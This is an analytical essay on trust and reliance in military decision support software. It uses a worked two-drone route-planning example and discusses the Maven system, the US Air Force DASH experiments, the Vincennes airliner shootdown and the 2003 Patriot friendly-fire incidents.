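# Automated decision support in military operations and route planning: trust, reliance and performance as tasks grow more complex

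## What these systems recommend and how reliance on them is measured

A decision support system (DSS) is software that offers a person information or a suggested solution, which the person may accept, change or reject. Armed forces use such systems to identify targets, match weapons to them, plan routes and compare courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans for a military task that state who does what, where and when. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* (Schadd, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a review by a NATO research group, describes systems ranging from a simple spreadsheet to complex software that draws on many kinds of data.

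People disagree about when decision support software should recommend actions rather than only show the situation. Some would let it recommend actions widely, because it can compare more plans than a staff officer has time for. Others would almost never let it recommend lethal or irreversible actions. A middle group would decide task by task, based on evidence that people plan better with the recommendation than without it. Much of the dispute depends on facts about users: whether they follow machine advice too much or too little, whether distrust protects them from bad advice, what happens as planning gets harder, and whether explanation, training or design helps.

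### Seven regions and two drones

Path planning means choosing routes, and the vehicle or aircraft for each, to gain the most value within limits of time, distance and risk. Suppose a planner has two surveillance drones and seven adjoining regions in a row along a valley. Intelligence staff have given each region a value in points.

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
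| Value | 12 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

The long-range drone can cover three adjoining regions and the short-range drone two. No region counts twice. (The rules follow a truck-routing experiment by Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, cut down to a size that a reader can check by hand.) Exactly twelve plans use both drones to their limit:

| Long-range drone | Short-range drone, with the total for the plan |
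|---|---|
| A-B-C (25) | D-E: 41; E-F: **47**; F-G: 38 |
| B-C-D (17) | E-F: 39; F-G: 30 |
| C-D-E (27) | A-B: 41; F-G: 40 |
| D-E-F (26) | A-B: 40; B-C: 39 |
| E-F-G (25) | A-B: 39; B-C: 38; C-D: 40 |

An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan with the highest total, can calculate all twelve totals and keep the largest. The best plan sends the long-range drone to A-B-C and the short-range drone to E-F, for 47 points.

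Now suppose the software uses a quicker method. It gives the long-range drone the richest three regions on the map, C-D-E, and then gives the short-range drone the best pair still free, A-B, for a total of 41. This plan obeys every rule and has the second-highest total, but it scores six points, or about 13 percent, less than the best plan.

A human planner can see at a glance that the proposal is legal, but to confirm that it is the best she must rule out all eleven alternatives. Finding one better plan is enough to show that it is faulty. The natural way to check, moving one drone at a time, fails here because every such move lowers the total. If she keeps the short-range drone on A-B and moves the other, the total drops to 40 or 39. If she keeps the long-range drone on C-D-E and moves the short-range one to F-G, it drops to 40. She will find the plan that totals 47 only if she moves both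 drones at once. She also cannot just skip the two poorest regions, B and G, because A would then have no neighbour to share a drone with.

### Showing, recommending and acting

Planners could use very different kinds of software for this valley. A display shows the map, the values and the drones, and leaves the planning to the planner. A recommender also gives a recommendation, meaning a specific action or plan rather than information about the situation. It may offer one plan or a ranked list. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander to compare. A list makes it easier to compare alternatives, but it doesn't help if the best plan is missing from it.

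Software could also launch both drones on its own plan after sixty seconds unless the planner cancels. That goes beyond decision support as defined above, because a planner who is too busy or unsure to cancel has in effect agreed to the launch. Schadd and colleagues distinguish support for a human decision maker from policies that decide with no human in the loop. An automatic launch that the planner can cancel falls somewhere between the two.

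The line between information and recommendation is not sharp. The 12 points on region A are already a judgement by a person or a model, and a display that colours A bright red pushes the planner towards it without proposing anything. Schadd and colleagues divide a DSS into data, a model and a user interface, and a fault in any of the three can spoil the plan. The value for A may be out of date, the search method may be too crude, as with the 41-point proposal, or the interface may cut region F off the edge of the screen. Redoing the calculation would expose the crude search but not the outdated value.

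### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, for instance by asking planners to rate from one to seven how much they agree that the software finds good plans. Reliance is following the software's output, or acting on it without checking. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a planner with one minute left may rate the software two out of seven but still submit its plan.

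Advice can be right or wrong and the planner can follow it or not, which gives four cases:

| | Planner submits the proposal | Planner rejects the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is the best plan (47) | Correct reliance | Under-reliance: she discards the best plan |
| Proposal is faulty (41) | Over-reliance: she accepts a plan she should have rejected | Correct rejection, though her own plan may be no better |

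Frame and colleagues use the words misuse and disuse for roughly the same two failures. In the bottom right-hand cell, a planner who rightly rejects the faulty proposal can easily end up with a worse plan, because ten of the eleven alternatives score 41 or less. Counting only acceptances and rejections misses this, which is a good reason to score the final plan as well.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can produce the outcomes called over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. For example, the planner sees that the plan scores 41 points and is legal, and stops looking. A different planner might try every single-drone change, find no improvement, and submit the same 41-point plan. She has also followed faulty advice, but only after looking for a flaw and failing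 to find it, and telling her to be more vigilant would probably not have helped.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is known to be better than the alternative. Researchers can test for it by telling some planners that a proposal came from a human analyst and others that the same proposal came from software, then comparing what the two groups do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) included both kinds of adviser in a target-identification experiment with West Point cadets.

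The literature divides automation bias errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when the planner launches the 41-point plan because the software proposed it. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Suppose the software normally warns the planner when a region's value is out of date, but tonight the warning fails. She has a message on her desk that the vehicles in A have driven off, but she leaves the plan unchanged because no alert has appeared.

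Anchoring means staying too close to a first proposed answer, even while correcting it. Suppose the software had recommended the worst of the twelve plans, B-C-D with F-G, for 30 points. The planner sees that E is worth 12, moves the short-range drone to E-F, reaches 39 and stops there. She has rejected the recommendation and gained nine points, but she is still eight points short of the best plan because she never questioned where the long-range drone went. A two-by-two table has no cell for a recommendation that was only partly corrected.

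### Why agreement is not reliance

A planner who submits the software's plan may have followed its recommendation or worked out the same plan herself. In an invented example, 60 of 100 planners working alone find the 47-point plan, and 20 settle on the 41-point one because giving the best triple to the long-range drone first is a natural method for people too. When the software then recommends the 47-point plan, 90 submit it. Agreement is 90 percent, but the advice changed the choices of only 30 people, out of a possible 40. If the software had instead recommended the faulty 41-point plan and 45 had submitted it, 20 of them would have made that mistake anyway.

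Kahn and colleagues measure reliance by asking people for an answer, giving them the advice, and then letting them answer again. A change between the two answers is much better evidence of reliance than agreement with the advice is. But this method may understate how much people rely on software that gives its recommendation first, because a planner who must answer first has done work that a hurried staff officer might skip, and she now has a plan of her own to defend. Comparing against a separate group that plans without a recommendation avoids this problem, although it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

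Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how good the system is on the task at hand. Good calibration means relying more on the system in the cases where it is good, which an overall acceptance rate cannot show. Suppose software is right on 80 percent of problems, and a planner accepts 80 percent of its proposals but cannot tell good ones from bad. Her acceptance rate matches the software's success rate, yet in 100 problems she accepts 64 good proposals and 16 faulty ones, and rejects 16 good ones and 4 faulty ones. That is 32 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if she had accepted every proposal.

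To judge whether a recommendation helps, four quantities are enough for a first pass. Let r be the share of recommendations that are good. Let s be the chance that the final plan is good after a good recommendation, and f the chance that it is good after a faulty one. Let h be the same people's chance of a good plan with no recommendation, which is the unaided baseline. With the software, the chance of a good final plan is

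r × s + (1 − r) × f

and the software helps when this exceeds h. As long as s is larger than f, that happens when r is greater than (h − f) / (s − f). If s is 0.95, f is 0.35 and h is 0.65, the software has to be right more than half the time. If people recover less well from faulty advice, so that f is only 0.05, it has to be right two times in three. Trust appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only through what it does to s and f.

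The formula assumes that all four numbers come from the same mix of problems. An h measured on easy routes is of little use for judging software that people will consult on hard ones.

### Four things that make planning harder

Task complexity is the number of options, constraints, interactions and changes that a planner must handle. If the valley grows to twenty regions and the planner has two drones of each range, the number of plans that use every drone fully rises from 12 to 6,006.

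Uncertainty does not change the number of plans, but it makes their values harder to know. Suppose the vehicles that make A worth 12 points may have left, in which case A is worth nothing. The 47-point plan still has the highest expected total as long as the chance that they remain is above five in twelve, about 42 percent. Below that, the planner does better to skip A and take a guaranteed 40 points from C to G. She cannot work out that chance by arithmetic. Military planners routinely face this kind of uncertainty. Schadd and colleagues give spoofed enemy positions as an example and also mention delays before accurate information arrives.

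Time pressure depends on the deadline. With the same map and values, a person can easily do twelve sums in ten minutes but has to rush to do them in thirty seconds.

Checking whether a recommendation is good often takes more time and effort as the task grows more complex, but this depends on what counts as good. If the commander wants the best possible plan, the checker in the longer valley has thousands of alternatives to rule out. If the commander only wants a plan worth at least 40 points, the checker can check this on the same map with one sum, however many regions there are.

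An experiment can easily change task complexity, the effort needed to check the software's recommendation, and time pressure all at once. Going from seven regions to twenty makes the task more complex and the recommendation more work to check, and it also adds time pressure unless people get longer to work. If people then follow the software more often, any of the three could be the reason. Frame and colleagues let people work at their own pace on maps of similar difficulty, which kept these pressures out of their comparison but means the study doesn't show what effect they would have.

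Public debate also mixes the four together. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this concern from a hearing in Washington in September 2026. The concern is that checking may take longer than the time available, which could be justified even when each decision is simple.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The best documented system is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied AI to surveillance footage. Much of its function is to display information. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in a video feed, and the map combines data that officers once had to collect from eight or nine separate systems.

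*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a Maven algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a given strike. The user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, selects one, and can order the strike from the same screen. This task closely resembles the drone problem, but with one target instead of seven regions. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) adds that the software recommends available weapons and proposes courses of action. In the targeting process that Defense One (2026) describes, a specialist matches munitions to targets and a lawyer advises the commander before the planners write a war plan, so several people still have work to do after the software ranks the options.

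Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level from October 1, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office in charge of the system had since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office on the president's orders. Maven is also no longer used only for targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a piece on the Pentagon's AI chief, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its uses.

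Officials tend to describe Maven's value in numbers of targets. Stanley credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither number measures reliance, because neither shows how many proposals officers rejected or what they would have chosen without them. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a separate American tool that would further shorten the time between proposal and decision.

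Kahn and colleagues describe two systems, Gospel and Lavender, that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend what or whom to strike and to search large databases of suspected combatants. A strike on the wrong person can't be undone, whereas a bad answer in the valley loses the planner six points, and the planner can fly again the next day.

Ukraine's Delta leans more towards providing information than making recommendations. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026) describes it as a cloud platform that combines satellite, radar and other data in real time. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) opens with an operator choosing which thirty live feeds to watch on Vezha, a Ukrainian video dashboard. However, Kahn and colleagues group Delta with Ukrainian systems that also supply algorithmic recommendations, so it is safer to classify each function separately than to label the whole platform. Germany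 is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta and will adapt it for its own forces, but without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

Newer Ukrainian projects tend to recommend actions. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) covers an in-house system meant to cut battle planning to minutes. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in October on two tools, only one of which makes recommendations. That tool ranks artillery plans and was still in trials. The other forecasts where and when Russian drones will attack and was ready to connect to the army's systems.

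## The case for letting machines recommend widely

People who want software to recommend actions widely argue first that it saves time. While a staff spends an hour planning one strike, other targets and threats to its own side go unaddressed, and an enemy who plans faster will usually act first. On this view, a commander who forbids software to propose plans is still taking a risk, because his plans will be slower and worse, and some of his own people or some civilians may die as a result.

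Frank Kendall, Secretary of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, holds a strong version of this view. Stassis (2026), in *Let the AI do it*, reported his remark that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". Anyone who agrees with Kendall that the machine should then decide should have little trouble with software that only recommends. He argues that a machine never gets tired or frightened, and that its makers can program it to hold fire except in defined cases. His examples are an Army range, where a rifleman decides whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and a flight in an F-16 that AI flew about as well as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. In both, everyone can see within seconds whether the machine did well. Headquarters staff who pick targets from surveillance data may not learn for weeks, if ever, that they were wrong.

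Kendall's conditions are that tests justify confidence in the machine and that it start out better than a human at his best. He would also use simulation to check whether operators' interventions were necessary, which is a direct way to count needless overrides.

Most supporters of wide machine recommendations would not let the machine decide. Task & Purpose reported in June 2026 that the retired general Joseph Votel favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. In the same article, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the main experiments, compares the software's job to that of a staff officer who prepares options for a general. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating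 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he described a later stage in which the computer makes all the recommendations and ranks them, and a person makes the final decisions from that ranked list.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Most of the evidence for this view comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In each round, software teams from several companies and one from the military spend about two weeks writing tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Military crews then try the tools in a simulated battle.

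The Air Force's DASH 1 experiment, in April 2025, covered working out possible actions against a target or towards another unit. The Air Force announced that decisions came seven times faster, that crews produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the machines made errors about as often as humans did, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The crew ran one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it, so practice may account for some of the gain.

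In July 2025, the DASH 2 experiment tested software that recommends the best available weapon for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with comparable accuracy. Equal accuracy at far greater speed is a reason to let software make recommendations, provided that crews don't spoil the good ones or accept mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

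Estimates of the speed gain differ. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on Ohlund's team, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is a 400-fold difference per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Ohlund put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The eight seconds cover only plan generation, and a crew still has to read the plans and pick one.

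A large number of options can also mislead. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to review the options for a single problem. In practice she will look at only the top few, so the ranking needs to put good options there.

A wide search can still find options that a person would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. This is probably the best argument for having machines recommend options rather than only display them, because a map of available aircraft would not have made him think of a satellite. He also said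 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He therefore stands to gain most from recommendations about those systems, but he would also find it hardest to notice when those recommendations were bad.

Supporters of wide use most like the figures from DASH 3, held in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel and the competing tools had to write courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft after damage to their base, or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard. If those figures held in the field, a staff could spoil a quarter of the software's good plans,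 fix none of its faulty ones, and still have about 73 percent viable.

### Who judged the plans, and against whom

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* names the people who scored the DASH 3 plans, though Breaking Defense says the Air Force evaluated them. Neither account explains what made a plan viable, how many plans the scorers read, or whether they knew which ones came from software. Scoring without knowing the source is easy to arrange and would matter here, because the Air Force team that ran the experiment also promotes the approach. A gap of 49 points is too large to attribute to favoritism alone, but its size is hard to trust without the scoring rules.

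The comparison also set the best machine against people in general. Picking the top scorer from several tools after testing tends to overstate its ability, since part of any winning score is luck. Using the best tool is reasonable because an air force would buy only that one, but it should repeat its score on new problems before anyone relies on the number.

Ohlund himself gave more caveats in an interview with Breaking Defense. The organisers had deliberately pushed people outside their normal training and put them under stress, with an hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 percent score had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use.

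Some of these caveats support the case for wide use. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure while the best tools retained everything. Real staffs also get too much to read and face problems they never trained for. So the 48 percent may be a fair estimate of how a stretched crew performs in an unfamiliar fight, though it is a poor one of how a trained crew performs at its usual work. An air force deciding where to allow recommendations needs estimates for both situations.

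Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors were independent and nobody caught them, about two plans in three would have no errors. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, in a larger experiment called MASH. Crews used one tool to propose possible actions against a target, a second to rank weapons for them, and a third to add the supporting aircraft and other support the strike would need. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who tested the software's logic while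 its developers sat directly behind them. This was a sensible way to improve the software in a fortnight but a weak test of its performance, because the operators had helped to shape it and had also had a week of practice.

The research laboratory's lead for MASH said the quality of the plans rose remarkably during the second week, but gave no figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Another DASH round followed in July. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Air Force Research Laboratory software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, which makes the scoring a little more independent of the users. Henley gives no accuracy figures either. Ohlund now wants to give crews ambiguous problems with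 no perfect answer, which will make it even harder to judge which plans are viable.

### Faster warnings over Iran

Supporters can also point to the use of an AI tool in operations against Iran. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft." *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that it took Top Secret threat intelligence, converted the relevant parts to the lower Secret level, and delivered them to cockpits in two to three seconds. People would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to do the same work.

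This plausibly saved aircraft, since a warning about a missile battery is of little use half an hour late. Conley said he had data to support the claim, though he did not tell the senators how many aircraft the tool had saved or how his staff had worked that out. But the tool, as he described it, gave crews better information about the battlefield without recommending what to do, so someone who opposed every machine recommendation in war could still support it. His account is good evidence that slow staff work puts lives at risk, and it suggests that software can remove some of the delay without proposing any action.

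### The Vincennes and the argument from under-use

Others argue that people already reject good help from machines, so the danger of relying on them too little deserves as much attention as the danger of relying on them too much. The best-known example is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar. On 3 July 1988, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

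In the usual account, the system's information about the airliner was correct and the crew acted against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* gave nearly this account, reporting that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily at an airliner's speed inside a civilian air corridor, that the ship's screens displayed this clearly, and that at least one other American ship nearby read the same information correctly.

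The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports part of that. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis had collected accurate sensor data. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported that the aircraft was losing altitude. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, and the investigators could not reconcile the reported descent with the recorded data.

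However, Aegis did not recommend anything for the crew to reject. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that the crew still had to judge this themselves. The ship's identification equipment registered a military code that Iranian F-14s were using, which probably led the crew to call the contact an F-14. But the airliner was not sending that code, which may have come from another aircraft. An operator had set the equipment to listen around the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away.

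The altitude error might have had a similar cause. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores whether the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft had been swapped. An operator who called up the airliner's old number would then have accurately read the other aircraft's altitude. If so, the crew mistakenly relied on a label without checking it, which is closer to over-reliance than to under-use.

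The displays made checking harder. Speed and altitude did not appear on the main radar screen, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, as the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* noted. Crowe recommended that designers consider adding a simple "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen. He doubted that a correct altitude would have changed the outcome, because the captain had less than five minutes from learning of the threat and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The report of a descent also came after the captain had permission to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe was defending officers of his own navy, so his guess about what the captain would have done deserves some caution, though the technical findings don't depend on it.

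Software that recommended whether to fire might not have saved the airliner. The aircraft had taken off from a partly military airfield, outside any scheduled departure time, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear sign that it was not an F-14. A program that gave most weight to those facts could well have recommended firing, while one that gave more weight to the steady climb might have advised the captain to hold fire. The case therefore supports putting crucial data where a captain can see it, but is much weaker evidence about recommendations.

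Better examples of under-use exist, but the evidence is thin. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that in cockpit tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. It also cites a Pentagon official's 2025 figure that fewer than 2 percent of the department's workforce used AI in their jobs. One pilot's refusal is an anecdote, and he may have been right. The 2 percent figure doesn't separate people who had no suitable tool from those who had one and distrusted it. Experiments on algorithm aversion, such as the one by Kahn and colleagues, can make that distinction.

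### Faulty plans in human hands

The obvious objection to wide use came from inside the Air Force's programme. General Claude told reporters that some of the DASH 2 software's plans would not have worked, and that the faults were subtle. He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Anyone can reject a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, but a reader must know both the weapon and the forecast to spot the infrared mistake. Breaking Defense observed that such errors are harder for people to catch.

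Supporters answer that the programmers had only two weeks. The Air Force said that changing one algorithm would have raised a DASH 2 tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, and such faults are easy to fix once someone has found them. In DASH 3, Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs that the software makes up. But that round did not properly test for the kind of fault that General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 percent score therefore does not show whether the best tool would have accounted for cloud.

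Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, is more cautious. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he said he would keep each use narrow enough for operators to have a good intuition of what the result should look like, so that they can check it. This safeguard is workable, but it gives up much of the appeal of wide recommendation, which can produce useful options that an operator's intuition would not, such as Mucheberger's satellite.

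Comparing machine plans with human plans also does not show how people respond when the software's plan is faulty. DASH 2 ended by comparing human-only crews with crews that had the tools, which is the right kind of comparison, but an overall result does not separate the effects of good recommendations from those of bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the software's outputs about "80% solutions" and said this increased her trust because they gave her a good foundation. Somebody then has to find what is wrong with the other 20 percent, and a planner who starts from a nearly finished plan risks anchoring on it.

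The Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the predictions were most wrong, their decision making degraded by more than 100 percent, even when the software also showed them data that did not support its predictions. Most participants were students, and monitoring patients differs from the work of a battle staff. But a researcher who scored only the algorithm would have missed this decline, and the published DASH and MASH results do not report how crews handled the faulty plans.

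Supporters of wide use can fairly reply that this matters less as the software improves. If only three plans in a hundred are faulty, a staff that approved every plan would still do far better than 48 percent. But if only 70 percent of plans were sound, as with that DASH 2 tool before its fix, a trained crew doing familiar work might well do better unaided. The reply also depends on treating all faulty plans as equally bad, which is tolerable for refuelling aircraft but much less so for a strike on a building that may have families in it.

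## The case for holding recommendations back in war

Some people think the risk of bombing families is reason enough to keep machine recommendations out of decisions to use force, or to allow them only rarely. Few of them object to software that draws maps or translates intercepted messages, but they worry about software that proposes targets, because they expect hurried people to approve whatever it proposes. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that the people working with AI may be a bigger danger than the AI itself. At the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio covered, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

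The international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that the speed and scale of AI-supported targeting leave too little room for the judgement that the laws of war require of commanders. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies how armed forces work with automated weapons, worries that each new system leaves operators a little less to decide, and that armed forces come to treat the smaller role as normal.

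### Why over-reliance costs more in war

Nobody can undo a missile strike, whereas a delivery company that follows bad routing software can refund its customers for late deliveries. A military route plan falls in between, since a poor one may only waste fuel, but one that runs through a minefield can kill the people who follow it. The greater the possible harm, the more reliable the advice has to be. Someone who thinks that one wrong strike outweighs fifty good ones would need more than 98 percent of strikes to be right for striking to be worthwhile. The same threshold applies to targets that people choose without software.

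An enemy also tries to make the software's recommendations wrong. Suppose the enemy in the valley parks inflatable trucks in region D, so that it looks worth 11 points rather than 4. A perfect optimiser will now recommend covering regions A to E for an apparent 48 points, but the drones will collect only 41, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the problem. Deception therefore threatens military route plans as well as strikes, whereas civilian planners rarely face anyone trying to misdirect their lorries. Deception also makes past accuracy a poor guide, because an enemy who learns how the software works can create more of the cases it gets wrong.

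Even without deception, conditions in war differ from those in testing. Routing software for a delivery company covers much the same roads every day, so its makers soon find out where it fails. Armed forces have to test mostly on ranges and in simulations. Vehicles and fuel behave much the same in peace and war, so the difference affects route planning less than targeting, though a peacetime map won't show which bridges the enemy has blown up.

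After a strike, planners often learn little about whether they chose the right target, because the attacker may see only rubble. A bad convoy route is easier to recognise, since the convoy arrives late and the drivers complain. If the records say a destroyed building was a barracks, staff may well count the strike as a success even if the records are wrong, and the next recommendation based on the same kind of record will look more trustworthy than it should.

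The time available to check a recommendation depends on the task. A staff can spend an evening checking the plan for tomorrow's convoy, while an air defence crew may have only a minute. A short deadline is less dangerous when the user has a quick check that doesn't depend on the machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whom Keating cites as the model of a human in the loop, correctly judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false. He later said he doubted it because it showed only five missiles, far too few for a real first strike.

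When many headquarters use the same software, one flaw can affect all of them. In route planning, if a database lists a weak bridge as strong enough for tanks, every convoy gets the same bad route, though the first to reach the bridge can warn the others. But American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to Keating, which left little chance to learn from one mistake before making the next.

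Many people also share responsibility for a strike. One agency maintains the data, a company writes the software, an analyst nominates the target, a lawyer advises and a commander approves. Each can assume that somebody else has checked. Several people may work on a convoy plan too, but the drivers who carry it out have a strong reason to check the route themselves, while the people inside a target have no chance to check the decision to strike it.

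### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it acts as a decision support system: it identifies and ranks threats, and a person decides whether to fire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two, Patriots shot down allied aircraft, killing three people. In the third, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

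The first shootdown, on 23 March, killed both crew of a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry the following year. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying, so the Patriot crew saw what looked like a missile coming at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

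The inquiry blamed several things besides the missing reply. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the weapons Iraq had, and the crew's training had not taught them to recognise false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found a chain of human and machine failures and put part of the blame on the system's displays, software and operating rules, which did not suit the mission. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics of the training said it emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Patriot's success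 in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot.

A system that seemed reliable could be so dangerous partly because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The same software would look close to perfect on a test range where almost everything in the air is a target.

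The Patriot cases are often cited as examples of automation bias, and the training and doctrine make that plausible. The Tornado case is a less clear example, because a more sceptical crew would have had almost no information to set against the missile symbol. If the symbol had been right, holding fire could have killed them. A data link and narrower criteria would probably have helped more than greater distrust. Bode and the international relations scholar Tom Watts used air defence systems, including the Patriot, to argue that human control can become meaningless when operators lack the time, understanding or information to question the machine. That describes the crew in the Tornado case well, but it does not mean they should have had only a display, because people working from a display alone would struggle to stop a ballistic missile in time.

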